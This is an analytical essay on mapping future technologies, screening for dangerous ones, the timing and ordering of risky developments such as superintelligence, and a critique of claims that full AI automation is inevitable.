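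Even a well-funded roadmap can be wrong about dates. In the late 1990s, chip makers expected to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light by the mid-2000s. They knew why they wanted the technique and roughly what it required, and they spent billions of dollars on it, but mass production began only around 2019.

The engineer Eric Drexler looks much further ahead with a method he calls exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes him explaining that it resembles the first stage of ordinary design but serves a different purpose. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, exploratory design leads to an understanding of what future manufacturers could make, rather than to a product as ordinary design does. A successful exploratory design sets a lower bound on what people could do with tools they do not yet have.

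Drexler's model is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who studied spaceflight before anyone could build a suitable rocket. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published the equation

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

To reach a low orbit, a rocket must be able to add about 9.4 kilometres per second to its speed, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning with oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed as a fuel, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket's starting mass must therefore be exp(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times its final mass, so about 88 per cent of the starting mass must be propellant. Such a rocket is difficult to build but physically possible.

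The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later, on a rocket that Soviet engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead. Tsiolkovsky could not have used the equation to predict the date or who would pay. The equation applies equally to satellites and missiles, so a government that blocked research on rocket physics to prevent long-range missiles would also have had to give up spaceflight.

According to a review on the website Fourmilab, Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* describes technology as a landscape with three regions: what people have already done, what physics rules out, and what people could do if they worked out how and could afford it. The reviewer's example of the third is a particle accelerator around the Earth's equator, which physics allows but probably nobody will ever pay for.

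Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, map one small part of the space of possible technologies in detail. They begin by distinguishing manufacturing systems that can copy themselves from those that can make only other things. A factory that can't copy itself can't multiply out of control, so this distinction identifies a safer form of the same general capability. But the number of possible designs grows very fast with the number of design choices. Just 50 independent yes-or-no choices allow more than a thousand trillion different machines.

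| Kind of chart | What it contains | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Historical tech tree | Inventions people made, and how some led to others | Whether other routes existed |
| Industrial roadmap | Targets a company or industry wants to reach, with dates | Whether the missing steps will work on time |
| Exploratory engineering | Capabilities that known physics allows | When, how or whether anyone will build them |

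Exploratory engineers can show that some dangerous capabilities are possible, but they can't show that an area of technology is safe. If nobody has designed a weapon of some kind, that may only mean nobody has thought of it. This is a problem for Ćirković, who wants the map to mark relatively safe directions as well as dangers.

### How far away a feasible technology is

Drexler's main application of the method is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products from individual molecules. The economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics allows it, but he argues in his Overcoming Bias post *My Critique Of Drexler* that this is weak evidence of how soon it will come. The same physics would also allow a few more centuries of growth at the present rate, or thousands of years of growth at a tenth of that rate. Hanson guesses that in the 27 years after Drexler's first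 book, people got 10 to 30 per cent of the way there, which he thinks leaves one to three centuries. At a constant pace, his percentages would leave 63 to 243 years. He criticizes Drexler for expecting a sudden arrival without giving a reason.

Drexler wrote in an essay for the Oxford Martin School that the path would not be short, and that the greatest obstacles were institutional and informational rather than technical. Funders and researchers first had to learn what was possible and then act on it. If he is right, the technology's arrival has depended mainly on whether people chose to pursue it.

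*Nanotechnology* (1995), an online notebook, gives a less flattering explanation. Its author found Drexler's vision convincing around 1990 but no longer believed it by 2004. In a July 2026 note, the author says that molecular technology has kept improving, but in a wetter and more chemical form than the rigid machines Drexler described. Even researchers Drexler inspired ended up working that way, and the author does not think this was because people were stupid or stubborn. The notebook also credits Drexler with bringing real nanotechnology forward.

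This doesn't refute exploratory engineering, because a design can be physically possible and still be a poor route, but it does suggest how a danger map could fail. Someone using Drexler's chart to look for risks in 1990 would have watched for rigid machines that copy themselves, and could have paid too little attention to biological laboratories, where scientists were making faster progress.

### From a known route to an arrival

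Ćirković describes mapping as "completely orthogonal" to technological determinism, meaning that the map's value doesn't depend on whether determinism is true. The map could include probabilities as well as fixed requirements. Even if every part of it were deterministic, he writes, it would still be only a map. It could show people where it was relatively safe to go, but it "cannot guarantee that we shall really arrive there".

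An example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose researchers know with certainty everything that a safe technology requires. Somebody still has to choose it, which has a probability of 0.8. If they choose it, the probability that they fund it to completion is 0.7. If they complete it, the probability that they finish before a dangerous rival appears is 0.6. Because each probability assumes that the previous step succeeded, the chance of arriving in time is

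0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34 per cent.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses the safe technology | 0.2 | 20% |
| Somebody chooses it but never completes it | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| Somebody completes it after the dangerous rival | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 22% |
| It arrives in time | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 34% |

Each step looks likely to succeed, but the project as a whole will probably fail. More detail on the map would not improve the odds, because the map is already perfect. Making the choice certain would raise the chance of success only to 42 per cent, and making the funding certain would raise it only to 48 per cent. The map still doubles the chance of success if researchers without it would have had only an even chance of identifying the right requirements, since their chance of success would then have been 17 per cent.

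Ćirković is right that people can map possible technologies whether or not determinism is true, but determinism would limit what they can do with the map. If people's decisions can't change the probability that a technology is chosen and funded, the map is only a forecast. His proposal to suppress dangerous research assumes that decisions can change that probability.

His best example of a failed arrival is cheap nuclear power. He writes that unwise political and cultural decisions in the 1970s and 1980s are the only reason it is not widespread. That is too strong, since nuclear plants are also difficult to build and have often gone over budget, but political decisions clearly mattered. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks separates four time scales between new research and widespread use. He thinks people often make bad predictions by jumping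 from one to another. A safeguard that works in a laboratory may still take decades to protect anyone.

Karl Schroeder's *Lady of Mazes*, a science fiction novel that Ćirković admires, also separates knowledge of technology from control over it. Its characters live in communities that each keep to a chosen level of technology. A complete database records what every invention requires, while a separate system, the tech locks, enforces the limits. In the real world, enforcement would be a job for governments.

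Ćirković thinks arrival also depends on how many people want to destroy civilization, and the second half of his paper is about them. He proposes that totalitarianism creates a significant share of such people. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavy surveillance meant to catch such people could then produce more of them. His main illustration is fictional and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect, so the paper is better evidence that the effect is possible than that it is common.

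### Finding two dangerous technologies in a thousand

So far we have assumed a perfect map, but a real one would contain mistakes. Suppose it lists 1,000 candidate technologies, of which two are dangerous. Experts screen them all, catching 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. That would be impressive accuracy for technologies that don't exist yet. The table gives the average results.

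| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

Of the 51.7 flagged technologies, 1.8 are dangerous, or about 3.5 per cent. The experts are accurate, but there are so many harmless technologies that even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. A government that banned everything on the list would give up about 50 harmless technologies to stop fewer than two dangerous ones. If a dangerous one could kill most of humanity, the ban might be justified, but the inventors of the harmless ones would have strong reasons to oppose it.

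A second, independent test of the flagged technologies, with the same accuracy, would raise the dangerous share of the list to 39 per cent. It would also raise the chance that at least one of the two dangerous technologies gets through from 19 to 34 per cent, because the experts could wrongly clear one in either test. In practice the second panel would probably share many of the first panel's assumptions and repeat some of its false alarms, so the list would shrink by less.

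These figures assume that both dangerous technologies are on the map. If each has only an 80 per cent chance of being listed, the chance that the first test catches both falls from 81 to 52 per cent. Dangers can also come from combinations of technologies. A thousand technologies form 499,500 pairs, and a 5 per cent false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 25,000 of them. The experts would also struggle to know their own accuracy, because they have seen very few technologies that turned out to be catastrophic.

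Some harmful technologies look safe when people adopt them. In a book reviewed in Physics World's *Exercising caution in the face of techno optimism*, the environmental scientist Vaclav Smil divides failed inventions into those that proved harmful, those that never fulfilled their promise and those that people have not managed to make. His examples of harmful inventions include CFCs, gases that chemists introduced around 1930 as a safe replacement for the toxic gases in refrigerators. Experts drawing a map of possible technologies at the time would probably have marked CFCs as the safe direction, because nobody had any reason to connect refrigerators with the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy that layer.

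### Acting too early or too late

CFCs also illustrate a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time people can see the need, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a similar problem in ethics, where advice tends to come either so early that it is speculative or so late that it has little effect.

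The Collingridge dilemma is a serious problem for mapping, because a map is most useful early on, when its makers know least. But Collingridge did not think the dilemma could not be overcome. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways to deal with it. Governments can keep their rules flexible and adapt them as people learn more, or researchers can try to predict early what may happen with and without regulation. Ćirković's map is an example of the second. Research funders have some experience with such early study. Genus and Stirling (2018) trace one approach to the late 1980s, when programmes began to examine the ethical, legal and social implications of work such as the Human Genome Project.

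A simple model helps to compare the two approaches. Suppose that, *t* years after a technology comes into use, the chance that people have recognised its danger is 1 − exp(−*t*/10) and the chance that they can still change course is exp(−*t*/10). If the two events are independent, the chance of both is zero at first, peaks at 25 per cent after about seven years and then falls.

| Approach | Best chance of a successful correction | When it occurs |
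|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | After 7 years |
| Mapping doubles the speed of learning | 38% | After 5.5 years |
| Flexible design halves the speed of entrenchment | 38% | After 11 years |
| Both | 53% | After 8 years |

The two approaches help equally in this model, and they work better together. This may be true of CFCs or cars, whose harm builds up over many years. It is much less true of a technology that could cause a catastrophe on its first use, since nobody would have time to learn from experience and adjust. People have to recognise the danger of such a technology before anyone uses it, and flexible rules cannot replace that foresight.

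The response to CFCs shows that late correction is sometimes possible. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to phase it out, partly because manufacturers could develop substitutes. They were also fortunate that the damage was gradual.

### When the map helps someone find the danger

A list of dangerous technologies is useful to people who want to cause harm. Ćirković mentions that Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction, was inspired by H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which described atomic bombs. Ćirković tells the story to defend his use of fiction, but it is also a warning that describing a weapon can help to bring it about. But Szilard later explained that reading Wells had also helped him understand what a chain reaction would mean, which was why he tried to keep his patent on it secret.

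In a more recent case, the map was a software model that separates safe molecules from dangerous ones. Researchers at a small American drug company normally used it to avoid toxic molecules, but in 2022 they reported that a small change made it search for them instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and some new molecules that it predicted would be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows how many would work, and making a nerve agent takes skill and materials that the software does not provide.

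The screening example shows why an inaccurate map can be useful to an attacker even if it is a poor guide for a government. Someone who tested the 1,000 technologies in random order would need to try about 334 on average to find one of the two dangerous ones. If both are among the roughly 52 flagged technologies, testing only those lowers the average to about 18. A ban on everything flagged would block about 50 harmless technologies, but these false alarms barely slow the attacker, who needs to find only one dangerous technology, while the government has to stop both.

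Secrecy could limit misuse, but researchers can't avoid a dangerous line of work if nobody tells them about the danger. How much to reveal depends partly on how close people are to building the technology. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria identified the danger from their expected biology, at least a decade before they thought anyone could create them, so they could explain it publicly without giving anyone a usable weapon. Their warning is probably the closest anyone has come to what Ćirković proposes. If a technology needs only a few more weeks' work, a public warning may do more harm than good.

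The people who map possible technologies may also want them to be built. The historian McCray (2012) describes enthusiasts who began promoting space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension from California in the 1970s, partly because they rejected the idea of limits. Such people are often the only ones willing to spend years working out what an unbuilt technology could do. Their physics can still be right, but they may look less carefully for dangers. A map for public decisions would also need contributors who hope the technology fails.

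### Uses for an incomplete map

Even a rough map can help people decide which technologies to examine. In the screening example, a flagged technology is about 17 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. A government could study the flagged 5 per cent closely and reserve bans for those that still look dangerous afterwards.

A map can also help people find the inputs that every known route to a dangerous technology requires. Suppose there are two ways to build a weapon, one using materials A and B and the other using A and C. Controlling B leaves the second route open, but controlling A closes both. Nuclear inspectors use similar reasoning when they monitor plants that can make highly enriched uranium or plutonium much more closely than steel or explosives. This works because physicists know the routes to a nuclear bomb very well, but a weapon nobody has built could have a third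 route that doesn't need A.

Writing the requirements down also exposes them to criticism. In *Has a technological dependency graph been made*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, one commenter agrees that it is better to make beliefs about technology explicit, but warns that this may make them harder to revise. A funder who relied on a 1990 map of nanotechnology could have kept looking for rigid machines long after researchers had moved to chemistry. Mapmakers can reduce this risk by dating each claim, recording their confidence in it, and stating what evidence would change their minds.

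## How speed and order change existential risk

People who have identified a dangerous technology still have to decide how soon to develop it and what to develop first. Both decisions depend partly on how the danger builds up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separates state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world stays in a given condition, from transition risks, which people run once, in passing from one technological condition to another. (He calls the latter "step risks".)

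### State risk and transition risk

Asteroids are a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out that, unless somebody learns to deflect asteroids, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The usual example of a transition risk is the creation of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Most of the danger would come soon after its creation. If it were safe, people could use it to protect themselves from other dangers, including asteroids.

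One technology can bring both transition risks and state risks. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counts the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk, because some people worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. That transition risk was over within moments, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. The nuclear arsenals that followed created a state risk that continues today.

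Developing a technology faster reduces any state risk the technology would end, because people are exposed to that risk for less time. But it may raise the transition risk by leaving less time to prepare. A delay during which nobody prepares only adds state risk, because waiting doesn't make a transition safer by itself.

### Whether to wait

Suppose a new technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people develop it now. If they get through safely, it ends all other existential risk. Until then, the world faces a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year. If people wait *t* years and the transition risk is then *p*, the total is

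total risk = 1 − 0.998ᵗ × (1 − *p*).

Waiting 20 years adds a state risk of 3.9 per cent. If people use the time to cut the transition risk to 5 per cent, the total comes to 8.7 per cent, which is lower than the 10 per cent risk of going ahead at once. But if the transition risk stays at 10 per cent, waiting raises the total to 13.5 per cent. Someone who believes that nobody can make the transition safer should therefore want to go ahead at once, and someone who believes in preparation should want to wait, even if they agree about the state risk and about how dangerous the technology is today. In this example, waiting lowers the total risk only if preparation brings the transition risk below about 6.3 per cent.

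A longer delay is not always better, even when preparation works. The table assumes that it halves the transition risk every 20 years.

| Years of waiting | State risk built up | Total risk if preparation works | Total risk if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| 40 | 7.7% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 18.4% | 26.3% |

The best delay here is about 17 years. Waiting 40 years is no safer than not waiting, and waiting a century nearly doubles the total risk, even though the transition itself has become very safe by then.

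However, a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year is much higher than most published estimates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the existential risk per century at about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, the same for climate change, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. Spread evenly over the century, the risk from nuclear war is only 0.001 per cent a year. The author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. On those numbers, delaying superintelligence by a year removes about a thousand times as much risk as nuclear war adds in that year.

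The guess about safety research is very uncertain, but even if it is a hundred times too high, a delay would still remove more risk than war, climate change and nature add. The author thinks the best argument for haste is that other new technologies might arrive during the delay. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the century, or roughly 0.03 per cent a year. That is far less than one percentage point, but it would exceed the reduction in risk from safety research if the research were a hundred times less effective than guessed.

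Bostrom also thought the state risk of a world without superintelligence was low compared with the transition risk. In *Superintelligence* he concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, because it would bring the transition forward. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of the book, gives Kenzi Amodei's objection. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of another civilization, so something must stop nearly all of those stars from producing a civilization that spreads through space. The obstacle probably isn't hostile superintelligence, which would itself spread visibly. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it could be a danger that comes before AI, and the state risk could be much higher than it looks. But the obstacle may just as well lie in the past, for example if life hardly ever begins, so this is a weak reason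 to hurry the transition.

### Growth as a way out of danger

Some economists argue that speeding up technology in general would make humanity safer in the long run. Suppose that at a middle level of technology, people have weapons that could end civilization but no good defences against them. The risk of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent a year at that level and close to zero before and after it. If people take 40 years to pass through it, the total chance of catastrophe is 18 per cent. If all progress is twice as fast, they take 20 years and the chance falls to 9.5 per cent.

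This is one of two reasons Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give in *Existential Risk and Growth* for thinking that general acceleration lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the yearly risk for a while. The other is that they expect richer societies to give up more for safety, because an extra pound of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose if civilization ends. Under good policy, risk can then rise at first and later fall as income grows, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows the same pattern.

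In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) found a similar curve using an earlier model, in which society can direct its research towards consumption or safety. He suggested that people may now be living in a "time of perils", able to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. But he added that if risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research fall quickly, people may be unable to avert an eventual catastrophe.

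In their 2025 revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize models in which stopping technological progress is perfectly safe. If a risky technology already exists, its risk remains after progress stops. In the example above, a society that halted progress at the middle level would face a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe over the next century, and a higher chance over longer periods. They find that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

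This is a good argument against stopping everything, but it depends on most of the danger being state risk. Suppose leaving the middle level also carries a transition risk of 5 per cent. The total risk at the slower speed is then 22 per cent. Doubling the speed still lowers the total if the transition risk stays the same. But if haste raises the transition risk above about 14 per cent, the faster society is in more danger than the slower one.

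The argument from wealth also depends on societies choosing their policies well. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on a 2019 draft objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Wealth alone does not remove this kind of pressure, which Dafoe also describes. If the pressure is strong, the curve may never turn down.

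The 2024 paper's result concerns acceleration that speeds up every kind of technology equally. It therefore doesn't show that anyone should speed up the most dangerous technology in particular. Someone could accept the result and still want defences to advance faster than weapons.

### When to switch off a dangerous machine

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing human extinction. People can switch it off at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk.

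Jones starts from an estimate that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. This ratio rises as they get richer. When it reaches ten, they should stop accepting a 1 per cent chance of losing that year of life in return for a 10 per cent gain in consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

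| Value of an extra pound after consumption doubles | Best time to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 years | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| A quarter as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| An eighth as much | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

People in the first row would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, while those in the last row would hardly use the machine. Economists disagree about which row is most realistic, so the model can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Its answer depends heavily on an assumption that has nothing to do with AI.

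Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer, because they are then trading one cause of death for another. For example, people who face a constant 1 per cent chance of dying each year live another 100 years on average. If a new technology halved that chance, they would live another 200. Someone who cared only about their own expected years of life would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of dying immediately to get the technology. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's similar point that someone who counts only the interests of people alive today has a reason to favour speed, since most of those people will otherwise die within a century.

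This reasoning leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and their loss is much of what makes a catastrophe existential. It can also support going slower because, as *Superintelligence 27* notes, people alive today have much more to lose from a catastrophe once society has a modest chance of greatly extending life by some other means.

Jones's example also assumes the opposite of determinism, because people can turn the technology off at any moment. If rivals kept it running for 40 years, people in the second row would face a 33 per cent chance of extinction instead of the 4 per cent at which they wanted to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's criticism applies here too, because nothing else threatens people once they stop.

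### Changing the order

The growth models address how fast technology advances, but Bostrom has been more interested in the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* he argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban might be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that can self-replicate in the wild could be fatal. He thought people could still affect how fast each technology developed and perhaps which came first, so he proposed differential technological development, in which vaccines, for instance, would arrive before new biological weapons.

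In the same paper Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying. People would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", but getting it early would help them with other threats, such as advanced nanotechnology. Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a risk of 10 per cent and the transition to nanotechnology 5 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and makes nanotechnology safe, the total is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first and doesn't help with superintelligence, the total is 14.5 per cent. But if people use the extra time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 5 per cent, the total falls to 9.75 per cent and Bostrom's preferred order loses its advantage. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen raises a further objection, that superintelligence would make matters worse if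 it helped attackers more than defenders.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's few paragraphs into a general approach for governments, charities and companies that fund research. It recommends delaying or halting technologies that increase risk, and advancing three kinds that reduce it. A related chapter by co-author Sandberg, also titled *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples of each.

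- **Safety technologies** change the dangerous technology itself. From the 1960s the United States fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorized use, though the military resented them and may have set some of the codes to a row of zeros.
- **Defensive technologies** protect people without changing the source of the danger, as a vaccine does.
- **Substitutes** do the same job with less risk. Solar power can replace coal, for example.

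Sandbrink and his co-authors say that the approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing, and that "both are sometimes viable". Their version is more modest than Bostrom's. It is also less determinist, because it includes the option of halting a technology. Nielsen likewise thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, which he compares to the locks on his house. They would not stop a determined burglar, but he still thinks they are worth having.

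Many proposals combine pessimism about preventing a technology with optimism about delaying it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the research group AI Futures Project argued that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until 2040. These claims are consistent because lowering a technology's arrival rate can greatly delay it even if it is still certain to come, and can also change which technology comes first.

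### A race between a safeguard and a danger

Suppose a safeguard has an arrival rate of 0.04 a year and the danger it protects against has a rate of 0.06, and that neither affects the other. In any short period, the danger is one and a half times as likely to arrive as the safeguard. The chance that the safeguard comes first is its share of the combined rate:

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.06) = 40 per cent.

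The chance that the safeguard comes first depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If general economic growth doubled both rates, that chance would still be 40 per cent. To change it, people would have to speed up or slow down one technology more than the other. Most safeguards take time to produce and distribute, so the last column of the table gives the chance that the safeguard arrives at least five years before the danger.

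| What people change | Safeguard's rate | Danger's rate | Safeguard comes first | At least five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.06 | 40% | 30% |
| Double the safeguard's rate | 0.08 | 0.06 | 57% | 42% |
| Halve the danger's rate | 0.04 | 0.03 | 57% | 49% |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.03 | 73% | 63% |
| Cut the danger's rate by nine-tenths | 0.04 | 0.006 | 87% | 84% |

The danger is certain to arrive eventually in every row, so someone could accept the completion conjecture and still think it worth raising the chance that the safeguard comes first from 40 to 73 per cent. Doubling the safeguard's rate changes that chance as much as halving the danger's rate does. But slowing the danger is more useful when people need time to put the safeguard in place, because it also lengthens the gap between the two.

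Encryption is probably the best current example of such a race. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects bank accounts and private messages. Sandberg describes how the US National Security Agency, Google and others set out to develop encryption methods that would withstand such a computer. The American standards agency published its first standards for these methods in 2024, before anyone was known to have a computer that could break the old ones. So people can deliberately work on a safeguard before a danger arrives, although this danger is not existential, and mathematicians knew precisely what the attack would be. The safeguard also has to be in place long before the danger arrives, because spies can store encrypted messages today and read them once the computer exists.

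Sandberg also gives historical examples in which a different order might have saved many lives. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and earlier vaccination could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas. He also imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons and so had settlements beyond the Earth that could survive a nuclear war. This second example is much less convincing, because nobody has built a permanent settlement in space in almost 70 years of spaceflight, and states with good rockets could have put the first atomic bombs on missiles immediately.

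### Whether order is easier to control than arrival

None of this answers Cremer and Kemp's question of why controlling the order of technologies should be easier than banning the dangerous ones. They add that nobody has properly shown that bans are a poor use of limited resources.

The best reply, from Sandberg's chapter, is that a ban on a technology anyone could build needs everybody to comply, while a safeguard needs only one willing funder. Suppose ten countries could build a weapon, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a ban. The chance that all ten do so is about 35 per cent. If a defence has ten possible funders, and each independently has only a 20 per cent chance of paying for it, the chance that at least one does is about 89 per cent. Bostrom's unilateralist's curse is that a single mistaken person can release something harmful, but the same ability to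 act alone is an advantage when the thing is useful. Sandberg adds that researchers tend to resist limits on their funding but welcome new money.

This is a strong argument for speeding up safeguards, but not for the other half of the strategy, slowing dangerous technologies, which faces most of the same problems as a ban. Funding a project also doesn't ensure that it succeeds in time. Sandberg warns against relying on his two most famous examples of acceleration, the first atomic bomb and the Moon landing, because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

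Cremer and Kemp are also right that connections between technologies matter. If the research that doubles the safeguard's rate also raises the danger's rate by half, from 0.06 to 0.09, the chance that the safeguard comes first is 47 per cent instead of 57 per cent. If it doubles both rates, the chance returns to 40 per cent and both technologies simply tend to arrive sooner. Vaccine research could raise both rates if people learn from it how to make viruses more dangerous.

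Funders also need to know which technologies are safeguards. Sandberg thinks people often disagree about whether a technology is good but less often about what makes things safer. Nielsen has found the reverse, that well-informed people give opposite answers about what makes things safer and each call their own answer obvious. For example, a missile shield looks defensive, but a country that trusted its shield might be more willing to attack first. Sandberg himself gives an example of a serious failure of foresight, in which Soviet censors in the 1960s let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers used the work to design stealth aircraft.

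Some of this disagreement disappears if funders follow Sandberg's advice to choose safeguards that act directly on the danger. A better mask blocks a virus whatever anyone thinks, whereas a missile shield affects safety largely through what rival governments expect and fear. That rule would exclude many of the hard cases, but also some technologies that might do the most good.

Bans and differential development can also work together. In the race above, a ban that stops nine tenths of the dangerous work gives the safeguard an 87 per cent chance of coming first. Funding alone would have to make the safeguard's rate ten times as high to get the same result. Combining the ban with a doubling of the safeguard's rate would raise the chance to 93 per cent.

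## The dispute over whether advanced AI is inevitable

Any plan to have a safeguard ready before a danger arrives assumes that people can speed up the safeguard or delay the danger. Barnett and colleagues think people have very little control over such timing. In an October 2025 essay, they compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from flowing into a valley. They conclude that machines will inevitably take over virtually all human jobs, and that people should welcome this.

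Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. Their essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, so they benefit if engineers believe it. That is a good reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Their most thorough critic also has an AI company.

### From a fixed sequence to full automation

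The argument has seven steps.

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in roughly a fixed order.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step, and there is often only one efficient way to do it.
3. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, attempts to prevent it fail.
4. AI that replaces workers will have such an advantage over AI that only helps them.
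5. Full automation is therefore inevitable.
6. Full automation will probably do far more good than harm.
7. People should therefore hasten it.

The evidence for the first two steps is independent multiples and what the Aztecs and the Spanish had in common. This is better evidence that people eventually gain a capability they want than that they gain it at a particular time or in a particular form. Barnett and colleagues add a recent example, inferring from the chip maker Nvidia's sales that enough computing power to train a system like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. GPT-4's developer trained it in 2022. The gap is short, but the computing power was there only because companies had bought the chips, so their spending decisions helped determine when it became available.

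They support step 4 by comparing two ways to clean. A person with a vacuum cleaner works faster but still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a good argument about what businesses would buy if the robots were cheap and reliable. It doesn't show that governments would have to allow them, so the conclusion depends heavily on step 3. No known case clearly contradicts step 3, but governments have rarely tried to give up a technology with so large an advantage.

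The authors also write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, but accept that people may be able to delay a technology. These claims are hard to reconcile. If two technologies are due ten years apart and people delay only the first by 20 years, the second arrives first. The order is safe from such delays only where one technology requires the other, or where the delays are short compared with the gaps between technologies.

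Steps 6 and 7 are partly moral claims, and inevitability supports them less than it seems to. People have a reason to hasten full automation if it is good, even if they could prevent it, and a reason to delay it if it is harmful, even if it is bound to come. If it is inevitable, they can still influence when it arrives. Barnett and colleagues favour an earlier arrival because automated research could bring medical cures that greatly extend billions of lives. They hardly discuss what people could do with an extra ten years of preparation. One critic replies that the way an inevitable outcome comes about still matters, just as it matters to passengers whether a car stops by braking or by hitting a wall.

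### Small events with large effects

Some critics deny that history follows a fixed course. They argue that a few people and moments have far more influence than the rest, so history could easily have gone differently. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have started a nuclear war. On this view, the effects of accidents, delays and individual decisions accumulate, so possible histories increasingly diverge.

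Petrov's decision shows that one person can affect whether civilization survives, which is central to existential risk. But it is only weak evidence against the claim that surviving civilizations end up with much the same technologies. Similarly, a small disturbance in the air can determine whether it rains in London on a given day next month, but not whether January is colder than July.

Accumulated delays also affect when an invention arrives more than whether it arrives. Suppose a technology needs four more discoveries in sequence, each with a constant arrival rate and an average wait of five years. The total wait averages 20 years, with a standard deviation of 10. If it needs 16 discoveries, the average is 80 years and the standard deviation is 20. The date is harder to predict, but the technology is still certain to arrive as long as none of the rates falls towards zero. To refute step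 5, critics would have to show that small events can permanently end a line of research.

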